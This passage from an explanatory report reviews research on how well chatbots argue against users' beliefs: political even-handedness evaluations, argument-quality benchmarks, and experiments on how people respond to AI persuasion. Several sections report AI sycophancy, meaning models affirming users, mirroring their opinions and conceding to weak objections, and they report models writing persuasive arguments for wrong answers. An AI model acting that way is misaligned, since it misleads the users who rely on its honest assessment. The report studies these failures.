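The replies differ most clearly in how they respond to the user's reason, which was that the return is guaranteed. The token reply suggests something risky, which the user had already ruled out. The steelman accepts that a guarantee matters and points out that a savings account has one too. It also compares the two interest rates, the best evidence on its side, and an adviser who tells clients to keep low-rate mortgages would recognise the reasoning.

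The facts in a strong opposing argument also have to be true. The user can look up whether an insured account really pays 4%, and how much tax they would owe on the interest. If the best account pays 1.5%, the main argument fails. A persuasive argument based on an invented interest rate would be worse than the token reply, because it could cost the user money.

The remaining test is whether hedging cancels the argument. The token reply makes only one point, in its second sentence, and the third sentence cancels it. The steelman also contains a qualification ("if you can get 4%"), but it is a condition the user can check.

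An argument can pass some of these tests and fail others. People who hold a view may accept a false statistic that supports it, and most of them may not know the best evidence for it. Researchers usually apply only one or two of the five tests, so a high score on one evaluation doesn't show that an argument is a steelman.

### Whether the other side would recognise it

The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, checks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough to pass for a person who holds it. Brand, Brady and Stafford tried a version of it on people in the UK in *The ideological turing test* (2025). They recruited 1,200 people, 200 from each side of three potentially polarising topics. Everyone gave reasons for and against their own position, and people from the other side rated how much they agreed with those reasons. An argument for the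 opposing view passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side.

Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Those who passed were also less likely to rate their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational. This doesn't show that learning the other side's arguments makes people more charitable, since charitable people may already have paid more attention to those arguments.

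If ordinary people can often write reasons that their opponents endorse, a chatbot that repeats the familiar case against a belief may give its user little that they couldn't have written themselves. To add more, it would have to supply evidence the user didn't know or find the weak point in their reasoning. The ideological Turing test can't detect whether it has done either, because the test measures whether people who hold a view agree with the reasons given for it. An excellent argument might therefore fail because it is unfamiliar, even though a popular slogan could pass.

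### Equal treatment of both sides

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists being able to pass this test among the company's goals for the model in political conversations. It then reports an evaluation that is easier to automate because it doesn't need people from either side. Researchers give a model two requests on the same political topic from opposing perspectives, for instance one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The evaluation uses 1,350 of these pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, assessments of evidence and funny stories.

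Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the replies for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusal of the task. A pair counts as even-handed if both replies engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. "Opposing perspectives" is in effect a measure of hedging, because a reply counts if it contains caveats, expresses uncertainty or presents the other side. The grader gives a probability for each property, and Anthropic converts it to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, so an even-handedness score of 95% means that 95% of the pairs passed.

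| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic considers the top four models roughly equal. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed.

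Anthropic treats a high score for opposing perspectives as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. That is welcome when someone asks an open question. But a user who asks for the case against their own belief already knows the case for it, and repeated caveats restating that case can turn a strong argument into a token one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* draws this distinction by counting selective coverage as bias only if the user did not ask for one side. The percentages in the table are averages over all task types, so they don't show how often a model hedged when simply asked to argue for something.

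The strength of Claude's counterarguments probably depends a great deal on whether the user asks for them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models towards a set of character traits that includes the belief that it isn't their place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Someone who tells Claude a political opinion and waits for it to object may therefore get a much gentler reply than someone who asks it to.

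#### Scores from 2026

Anthropic now reports the same evaluation in its system cards, which describe its testing of each new model. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 94.5% for even-handedness in April, compared with 97.4% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview included opposing perspectives slightly more often (47.0% against 43.9%) and refused much more often (13.5% against 4.0%).

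In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gave Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell again, from 5.1% to 2.1%. Part of the gain in even-handedness came from requests to convince the user of a given position, the task in this evaluation closest to asking for a counterargument. Anthropic has updated the evaluation since 2025, so small differences from that year's scores mean little.

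Claude models also seem to be hedging more. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, and in the Claude app, Fable 5.1 did so more than any other recent Claude model. For the reason above, this could be good or bad for someone who wants a model to argue against them.

#### What a high score leaves open

With scores this close to 100%, the evaluation doesn't distinguish a good opponent from an excellent one, and it wasn't designed to. It compares two replies with each other, so a model that writes two equally mediocre essays passes. The even-handedness score also doesn't measure whether the facts in the essays are true. The September card reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect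 ones.

The prompts are also calm. Each is a short request with one reply, mostly about American politics, so the user never argues back. A request for the Republican case on healthcare also sounds like it comes from someone who wants to hear that case. A model could score very well by giving users the arguments they want, and still give weak ones to users who ask it to attack their beliefs.

When Anthropic had other models regrade some of the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders on a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent than people, but they may overlook the same things. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the graders disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes accepted token opposition, passing pairs in which one reply only observed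 that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. Claude marked those pairs down. GPT-5's leniency was most noticeable when it graded Llama 4.

The Claude grader gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model, which counts against a strong bias towards Claude's replies.

### Judging the arguments themselves

*Measuring political bias in Claude* has a grader compare two replies. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each argument separately to see whether a model does equally well on both sides. It uses about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether to sacrifice one patient to save four, or whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The five models tested, all now old, were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Each model wrote an argument of up to 100 words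 for each of two opposing answers. A second copy of the same model then scored each argument from 0 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth.

When both cases were well written, the judge often gave them the same score, whatever they argued for. Radharapu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can write equally persuasive arguments for contrasting views.

This evidence is weak for several reasons. The judge was the same model as the writer, so it may have missed whatever the writer missed. Scores out of ten are also coarse, and the judge stated a preference much more often when it saw both cases side by side. Even with separate scores, ties were less common on controversial questions than on some of the others. The researchers also used another copy of the model as a critic to stop the writer from conceding to the other side. A user who types "argue against me"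 into a chatbot normally has no such critic, and conceding halfway through is one of the most common ways an argument becomes token opposition.

Human judges avoid the problem of a model grading itself. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, took 50 arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. That makes the material unusually close to a requested counterargument. Four models wrote replies, with supporting information from Wikipedia, and three annotators from the freelancing site Upwork rated them from 1 to 5. They rated how well argued each reply was, how well it countered the original post, and how relevant it was. Each model wrote once after training on this particular task and once after training only on other tasks to do with argument:

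| Model and training | Well argued | Counters the post | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 22B, this task | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.67 |
| Mistral 22B, other tasks | 2.68 | 2.81 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3 32B, this task | 3.23 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3 32B, other tasks | 2.51 | 2.74 | 2.09 |
| Mistral 7B, this task | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| Mistral 7B, other tasks | 2.46 | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, this task | 2.25 | 2.47 | 1.98 |
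| Phi-3.5-MoE, other tasks | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.03 |

Relevance is the lowest score in every row. The models were better at taking the opposite side than at addressing the specific post, a weakness also seen in the token reply about the mortgage. Without training on the task, they were also better at disagreeing than at supporting the disagreement with good reasoning.

These are small open models that the researchers fine-tuned, and the best chatbots of late 2026 would presumably do far better. The annotators didn't rate any replies by people, so we can't tell whether 3.49 is close to a good human debater's score.

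In *ArgBench*, Ajjour and colleagues tested eleven models on 46 tasks and found that the models had the most trouble overall with judging the quality of arguments. GPT-4.1, the strongest, scored 0.477 on these tasks (on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means matching the human labels perfectly), compared with 0.664 on tasks such as identifying which side an argument is on. People disagree about argument quality themselves, so nobody should expect a perfect score. But models also did the grading in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* and in Anthropic's evaluation, where the same weakness could affect judgments of argument quality.

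### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

A skilful counterargument can mislead a user whose belief is true. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences for wrong answers to 2,052 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. They then opened a fresh session and had the model answer the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument for the wrong answer and asked again.

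Most models usually wrote these arguments when asked. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time, and the average across models was 13.2%. Refusals did little to show whether a model could answer the question correctly, since models refused an average of 13.5% of the time on questions they could answer correctly and 11.6% on questions they got wrong.

The arguments were often effective. Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. The models that were hardest to move also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. Arguments by GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma 4 changed other models' answers at least 57% of the time on average, while those by Llama 3.1 8B did so 24% of the time. (Part of that gap is an artefact. Each model's average leaves out its own answers, so the steady models' averages include the very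 unsteady Llama and Llama's doesn't. If all the arguments had been equally persuasive, the averages would still have been about 54% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for Llama.)

Some features that people might take as signs of a strong case made little difference. Ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2% of answers and one-sentence arguments changed 48.4%, although two of the mid-range models changed their answers noticeably more often in response to longer arguments. The arguments that failed had a more confident tone than those that worked.

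The subject mattered much more. Models gave up 20.9% of their correct answers to questions in elementary mathematics and 80.8% to questions about moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a mathematical answer can be checked step by step, while questions in the humanities leave more room for a plausible alternative. People are also likely to want counterarguments on humanities questions.

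The flip rate in this experiment is the rate of harmful reversals, h, among model readers. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't measure beneficial corrections, b, so we can't tell from their results whether such arguments would raise or lower accuracy overall. People may also resist some arguments that sway models, and vice versa. But the experiment does show that a recent model can argue for a false claim well enough to mislead other capable models. If it argues about as well for falsehoods as for truths, users can't judge which side is right by how eloquent its argument is.

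### When the user states an opinion

In the studies so far, the models were told which side to argue for but not what the user believed. Someone who asks a chatbot to argue against their own belief has to reveal it, which might trigger sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with the user.

Sycophancy could make a model's counterarguments stronger or weaker. A model trained to please might follow the user's instruction and argue hard, or it might praise their reasoning and then raise two minor objections. The experiments below don't settle this, because they test whether a model's own answer moves towards the user's, and nobody in them asks the model to argue against the user.

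In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the user claims to believe one of the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and the model counts as sycophantic if it then chooses that option. The experiment builds on earlier work which found that models reliably adopt a wrong opinion when the user states it.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a neater test with 60 everyday disputes, such as whether roommates should wash the dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak overnight. Each dispute has two versions, identical except that a position is "my" opinion in one and "their" opinion in the other. A model that judged only the content would support the position equally in both. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the model query a copy of itself that doesn't see the biasing detail. The two models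 in the study mostly adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions into line with those of a model that had never seen the detail.

A user can do something similar by hand, by opening a new chat and presenting the belief as somebody else's. The person with the 2% mortgage, for example, needn't mention that the mortgage is theirs. This removes the reason for flattery, but these studies didn't test whether it produces better counterarguments.

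#### Giving reasons

A strong opposing argument attacks the user's actual reasons, so the user has to supply them, but doing so may pull the model towards the user's side. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) asked four older models how far they agreed with 62 political statements, on a scale from −2 to 2, and then added an argument for or against each statement. Command R's average went from −0.38 with no argument to 0.39 with supporting arguments and −1.04 with opposing ones. Mistral's moved the same way. But supporting arguments left DeepSeek-R1 about where it had been, and Llama 3.2 became slightly more favourable even with opposing arguments when they came in the same message as the statement.

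The mortgage example suggests that the reasons are still worth including. Without the word "guaranteed", nothing in the prompt would indicate to a chatbot that the stock market was irrelevant. Presenting the reasons as another person's would let the chatbot use them without revealing that they are the user's. This won't remove the effect Kaur measured, though, because her prompts didn't say that the arguments were the user's own.

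#### Arguing back, and what came earlier in the chat

A model may open with a strong argument and still abandon it when the user first objects. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up message than when they were given both positions at once to assess. They gave way more often when the counterargument included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when it gave no justification.

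*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found something similar over longer exchanges. It tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with another model playing the user and a third scoring the conversations. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when the simulated user asked direct questions and 79% when it argued. Most of the assistants that had seemed to hold a position ended up mirroring the user. A chatbot that concedes after being asked to argue the other side would quite possibly have conceded to a bad reply too, so the user shouldn't treat the concession as support for their belief. Kim and Khashabi's comparison suggests it would be better to finish by putting the counterargument and the reply together in a new chat, without saying who wrote which, and asking which is stronger.

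A model's own earlier messages in a conversation could also matter. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal and colleagues told models that the wrong argument was their own, written in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for the most affected. A chatbot that has agreed with someone for ten messages might likewise struggle to argue convincingly against what it has just written, though the experiment did not test this.

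Many chatbots also store facts about a user between conversations, as ChatGPT did for Caddy, the journalist who asked it to change her mind. This memory could help a model find the objection a particular person will take seriously, or the one they will enjoy most. None of these experiments tested this, but doing so would not be hard. Researchers could request the case against the same belief from a fresh account, from one whose stored facts show that the user holds it, and from one whose stored facts suggest that the user rejects it. People who reject the belief could then rate the arguments without knowing which account each came from.

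### Asking "could you be wrong?"

A user can ask a chatbot to argue against its last answer instead of the user's own view. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, borrows this idea from research on considering the opposite. He argues that a model has often learned the relevant counter-evidence in training but leaves it out of a short, confident reply unless asked.

Hills's best example is the "too much choice" effect, the popular claim that people with more options find it harder to choose or end up less satisfied. He asked ChatGPT-4o about it in July 2025 and got an explanation of the effect, evidence for it and advice on avoiding it. The reply didn't mention that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", the next reply mentioned the controversy over the effect.

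In another example, he gave ChatGPT a question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models would admit ignorance. ChatGPT chose an answer and justified it at length. After the follow-up question, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional. In a third example, it matched "home" and "family" with Sara and "career" and "office" with John, then explained that it had followed gender stereotypes.

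Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But he chose cases in which the first answer was flawed, and he didn't measure accuracy. The question also encourages a yes. A model that answered "Yes, I could be wrong" and listed some reasons after every reply would look just as good in these examples, but it would also cast doubt on answers that were complete and correct. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change a substantial number of answers. A fair test would include plenty of correct first answers and count how many the model then made worse.

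Hills also recommends repeating the question. When he did this with a moral dilemma, ChatGPT first listed familiar biases and only later named a less familiar one that other researchers had detected in it, a preference for doing nothing. Repetition can evidently help, but it can also go on indefinitely, because a model can nearly always produce another reason.

Asking a chatbot "could you be wrong?" is different from asking it for counterarguments, and the question's effect on the user depends on what the chatbot has just written. If it has agreed with the user, the question indirectly asks for the case against the user's own view, and may avoid some of the flattery because it targets the model's answer. If it has just argued against the user, the same question produces reasons to dismiss the counterargument, and a user looking for permission to keep their belief will find it in those reasons.

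Asking about particular facts is more useful at that point. The person with the mortgage could ask what would have to be true for the savings account to be the worse choice. A good answer would mention tax on the interest and the chance that the 4% rate will fall, and the person can look into both before moving any money.

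## How people respond when an AI argues against them

People can dismiss a good counterargument or accept a bad one. Researchers have found that people sometimes resist an AI's arguments and sometimes give in to them. But most of the experiments concern relationships, politics or matters of taste, so they rarely show whether resisting or giving in was a mistake.

### Dismissing the argument

In 2026, University of Michigan researchers studied how 482 American adults responded when an AI agreed or disagreed with them about interpersonal dilemmas. Agreement made people more confident. Disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them view the AI less favorably.

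If this holds more widely, people could become more confident even when a chatbot's answers cancel out. Suppose someone asks twice about a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot sides with them once and with the sister once. They would probably end up more confident despite having learned nothing about who was right. The chatbot is also more likely to side with them than with the sister. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, models are 49% more likely than people to affirm the view of someone asking for advice.

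People may also dislike opposition even when they find it useful. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

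People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, so people who want a chatbot to challenge them probably have to ask it to.

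Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned but, as Lee points out, not whether anyone made a better decision. Each person had only one conversation, about one kind of problem. The longer replies are also hard to interpret, because people also write more when they are defending themselves.

People's expectations can affect whether they dismiss an AI that disagrees with them. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on AI recommendations. When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. They reacted differently when something unexpected had already happened. This suggests that people dismiss counterarguments most easily when everything seems to be going well, which is also when overconfident people are least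 likely to look for them.

Political opinions can be just as hard to move. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they had chosen with GPT-4.1 in September 2025. The researchers assigned the chatbot a party and a position, so a Democrat might talk to a Democratic chatbot that disagreed or a Republican one that agreed. Chatbots that disagreed, whichever party they were assigned, did not make people's positions detectably more or less extreme than a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

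After a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, people felt less warmly towards that party and thought its members' views were further from their own. Most of the conversations' effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. Participants were less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations, even though objective measures of discussion quality stayed the same or improved.

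*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) followed people over time and found that some stayed close to their first opinions despite repeated exposure to AI arguments. People were more susceptible if they trusted language models more, or were more agreeable or extraverted. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking things through, were also more susceptible, so laziness is unlikely to explain all the changes of opinion. Some of the resistance may have been justified, since about one in six conversational turns contained fallacious reasoning, whether a person or a model wrote it.

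### Giving in

People seem to argue less when they think their opponent is a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments, run with a co-author, Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and had been instructed to persuade each person of the opposite view.

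Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or its position was in effect hard-coded. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change its mind.

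Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue back lose a source of resistance to persuasion. Further experiments support this explanation. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. Tomaino reports that the advantage disappeared when people received a single message they couldn't reply to.

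The people who argued less were not necessarily uncritical. The researchers counted only the objections that participants typed, and a person can think of an objection without typing it. Rebutting an argument can also help people find the flaw in a bad argument or lead them to reject a good one. There is no agreement on whether morning or evening exercise is better, so the experiments can't show whether the people who argued less missed a flaw or avoided rejecting a good argument.

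The same research raises doubts about the longer replies that Hall and Hart reported. A person who writes three paragraphs to a challenging chatbot may be examining their relationship or building a better defence of what they did. To tell which, someone would have to read the replies and count the reasons for and against.

The belief that AI can't be persuaded is also largely mistaken. As the previous section described, models often abandon a position when the user objects, even if the objection is poor. Users who notice this may start arguing with chatbots as they do with people, and would then lose whatever they had gained by listening.

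#### Less extreme views

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested whether a chatbot can moderate people's political opinions. They ran two experiments in early 2025 with a total of 1,035 American adults. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their views were most extreme. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model for its time, then argued against what they had written. A control group chatted with it about firefighters instead. Everyone had to send at least six messages.

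In both experiments, one version of the chatbot was blunt, and another acknowledged the person's point of view and asked questions, as a good listener would. Hruschka and Appel then measured how far people's opinions were from the middle of the scale, up to a maximum of 5 points. Compared with the firefighter group, the blunt chatbot reduced this distance by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening one by 0.27. Both effects were statistically significant across the two experiments, but the groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment alone.

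A standard deviation here was a little over a point, so the arguments moved people by about 0.3 points. The average participant, counting the firefighter group, moved by about 0.6, so people who heard no argument must have moved by roughly a third of a point. This is expected when researchers pick out each person's most extreme rating, because extreme ratings tend to be milder the second time. Comparing opinions before and after, without a control group, would have made the chatbot seem about twice as persuasive as it was.

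The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to opinions on the issues, but it made a large difference to feelings. Compared with the blunt chatbot, the listening one raised participants' ratings of how warmly they felt towards people who disagreed with them by 0.55 standard deviations. It also made people more willing to talk to someone with opposing views, and far more willing to talk to the chatbot again. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States in which respectful counterarguments also made people more open to other views, as did arguments based on evidence rather than emotion. A user who asks a chatbot to be brutal may therefore be no more likely to change their opinion, and may be less inclined to ask again.

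*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to take a more moderate position. In December 2024, 811 American adults chose a position on support for Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, which meant keeping support as it was. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade the rest to move to 4, using arguments that Walter had fact-checked. The same model also discussed support for Ukraine with a control group, but tried to make them feel validated in their opinions.

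Most people in both groups kept exactly the same opinion, but enough of those who faced the persuasive chatbot moved to bring their group's average 0.39 points closer to the centre, relative to the control group. The difference was still significant about a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study. People who faced the persuasive chatbot were also slightly less certain of their opinions afterwards. They enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less than the control group did, but reported hearing more that was new to them.

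The average therefore combines a majority who kept their views with a minority who changed them, in a single six-minute chat about one issue. We can't tell from this experiment whether either group was right. Walter chose the middle of the scale as a neutral target because people can agree that polarisation is bad without agreeing on a position. But the middle isn't necessarily correct, and a person who has good reasons to answer 7 becomes less accurate by moving to 5. Hruschka and Appel's measure has the same limitation.

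### What labels and warnings do

Tomaino's participants yielded more to an AI than to a supposed person. *How AI sources can increase openness* also found, in four studies with 2,061 participants, that people were more receptive to opposing messages from an AI than from a person. They saw the AI as less biased, more informative, and less intent on persuading them. The evidence that this changed their opinions was only preliminary.

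Other researchers have found no effect of the label, or the opposite effect. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes an experiment in which Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. Half the experimental conditions presented the model as an AI, and the other half as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and belief in the other ideas by about 6, whichever label people saw. However, only 45% of those who saw the "expert" label described their partner as human when asked, which weakens the comparison.

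The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell overall, but it fell further among participants who thought they were talking to a human.

The subject being argued about may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody can produce decisive evidence about when to exercise, so whether a participant gives way may depend mostly on how hard they argue. A conspiracy theory involves dates, documents and physical facts, and a model that can supply these may be persuasive however it is labeled. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied both the label and the subject.

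People who request a counterargument may also respond differently to the AI label. The participants who thought an AI had little intention of persuading them had not asked it to persuade them. Someone who types "convince me I'm wrong" knows the reply is meant to persuade, so they have more reason to stay wary.

#### Warning people about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond when they have a specific reason to be suspicious of the AI. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, each participant had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

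Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger version also mentioned the possible political affiliations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who got no warning, 0.93 among those who got the milder one and 0.86 among those who got the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced the shift by 28%.

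All the participants talked to the model, so nobody knows how far their answers would have moved without it. Some of the 1.20-point shift may be the same drift that Hruschka and Appel's firefighter group showed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison also selected people for the strength of their views. If 0.3 points of the shift would have happened anyway, the warning reduced the conversation's own effect from 0.90 to 0.56 points, a drop of 38% rather than 28%.

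The transcripts fit Tomaino's account well. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more instead of dismissing the model. A note saying only that models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct the bias was significantly less damaging than either partisan warning.

If one accepts the economists' consensus, DiGiuseppe and Robison have a fairly good standard for judging which views were correct. Among people who got no warning, 34.4% dropped the misconception completely or switched to the consensus view, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning. The warning therefore prevented about a third of these beneficial corrections. But everyone in the experiment started out wrong, so it can't show how many harmful reversals the same warning would have prevented among people who started out right. If the warning had reduced both by the same proportion,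 it would have been no better than the general wariness discussed in the first section, which can't make a harmful chatbot helpful.

The warning had a further cost, as it left people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

### Why the results differ

There is little evidence that arguments have to come in a conversation to persuade people. In August 2025 Walter ran a second experiment, on immigration, with about 280 people in each of three groups. One group talked to GPT-4o, another talked to a person from the other side of the issue who would earn a dollar for changing their mind, and the third read a list of arguments. The arguments in all three groups came from the same list, though the human persuaders could use their own.

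People who read the list and people who talked to the AI both moved significantly towards the middle. Those who talked to a person did not move significantly, but the three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it dealt best with their individual concerns. People who reported learning something new tended to move further, especially if they trusted the source, but enjoyment did not predict movement once Walter controlled for learning and trust. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared single messages with interactive chats on immigration and schooling, and also found few significant differences between formats among people who started with similar opinions.

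The format affects the comparison between AI and people, because a reader who can't reply can't argue with either. But for someone deciding how to use a chatbot, these results suggest that one well-made list of objections may work as well as a long exchange.

New information probably matters more. In a personal dilemma, a chatbot usually has only the user's account of what happened. It can suggest that the sister was tired or felt ignored, but the user knows her and can reject each suggestion at once. On a policy question like rent control, the chatbot can describe studies the user has never heard of. This may be why the Michigan participants' confidence barely responded to disagreement, while many of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants reversed their views after three rounds. The two studies also measured different things and chose participants differently, so the comparison is loose.

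Researchers can also give chatbots quite different goals when they have them disagree with people. Walter and DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed theirs to persuade people of a particular conclusion. Kim and colleagues gave theirs the identity and opinion of a partisan, because they were studying how people react to partisans who defy expectations. A person can hear someone from the other party explain their position and find it reasonable, yet see no reason to adopt it.

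None of these experiments let participants ask for opposition; the researchers decided who would face it (Hall and Hart; Tomaino and Jung; Hruschka and Appel; Walter; Kim and colleagues; DiGiuseppe and Robison). People who ask for counterarguments have shown some willingness to hear them, so they may take less offence and dismiss fewer of them. They may also be people who already had doubts and would have changed their minds anyway. Or they may ask only about beliefs they feel secure in. An experiment could test this by offering everyone the chance to request a counterargument, then giving one to a random half of those who accept and a random half of those who decline.

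### What an argument made to order is worth

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much someone should change their mind after reading a counterargument. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that one of their beliefs is wrong. They ask a chatbot for the case against it, and the chatbot writes one, as it would have if the belief were true. The chatbot's disagreement is therefore no evidence that the belief is wrong, but the strength of its case might be, if strong cases are easier to find against false beliefs than against true ones.

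Let the person find the case strong 80% of the time when their belief is wrong, and 50% of the time when it is right. For a hundred such beliefs:

| | Strong case | Weak case | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Belief is right | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| All | 59 | 41 | 100 |

Of the 59 strong cases, 24 (41%) are against beliefs that are wrong. A strong case should therefore raise the person's doubt from 30% to about 41%, so they should still think they are probably right.

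A weak case should make people more confident in their belief. Only 6 of the 41 weak cases are against wrong beliefs, so doubt should fall from 30% to about 15%. Strong cases raise doubt enough to offset this, so the average over all hundred beliefs stays at 30%. Someone who feels less sure after every counterargument, strong or weak, is either overreacting or was too confident before they asked. If they can predict that asking will lower their confidence, they should lower it before asking.

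The result depends on the gap between the two percentages:

| Strong case if the belief is wrong | Strong case if it is right | Doubt after a strong case | Doubt after a weak case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

If strong cases against a belief appear 80% of the time whether the belief is true or false, seeing one should not change how much the user doubts it. The last row describes a model that can argue almost anything well. The user learns almost nothing when this model writes a strong case, but learns more from its rare failures, because a belief it can't attack convincingly is more likely to be true.

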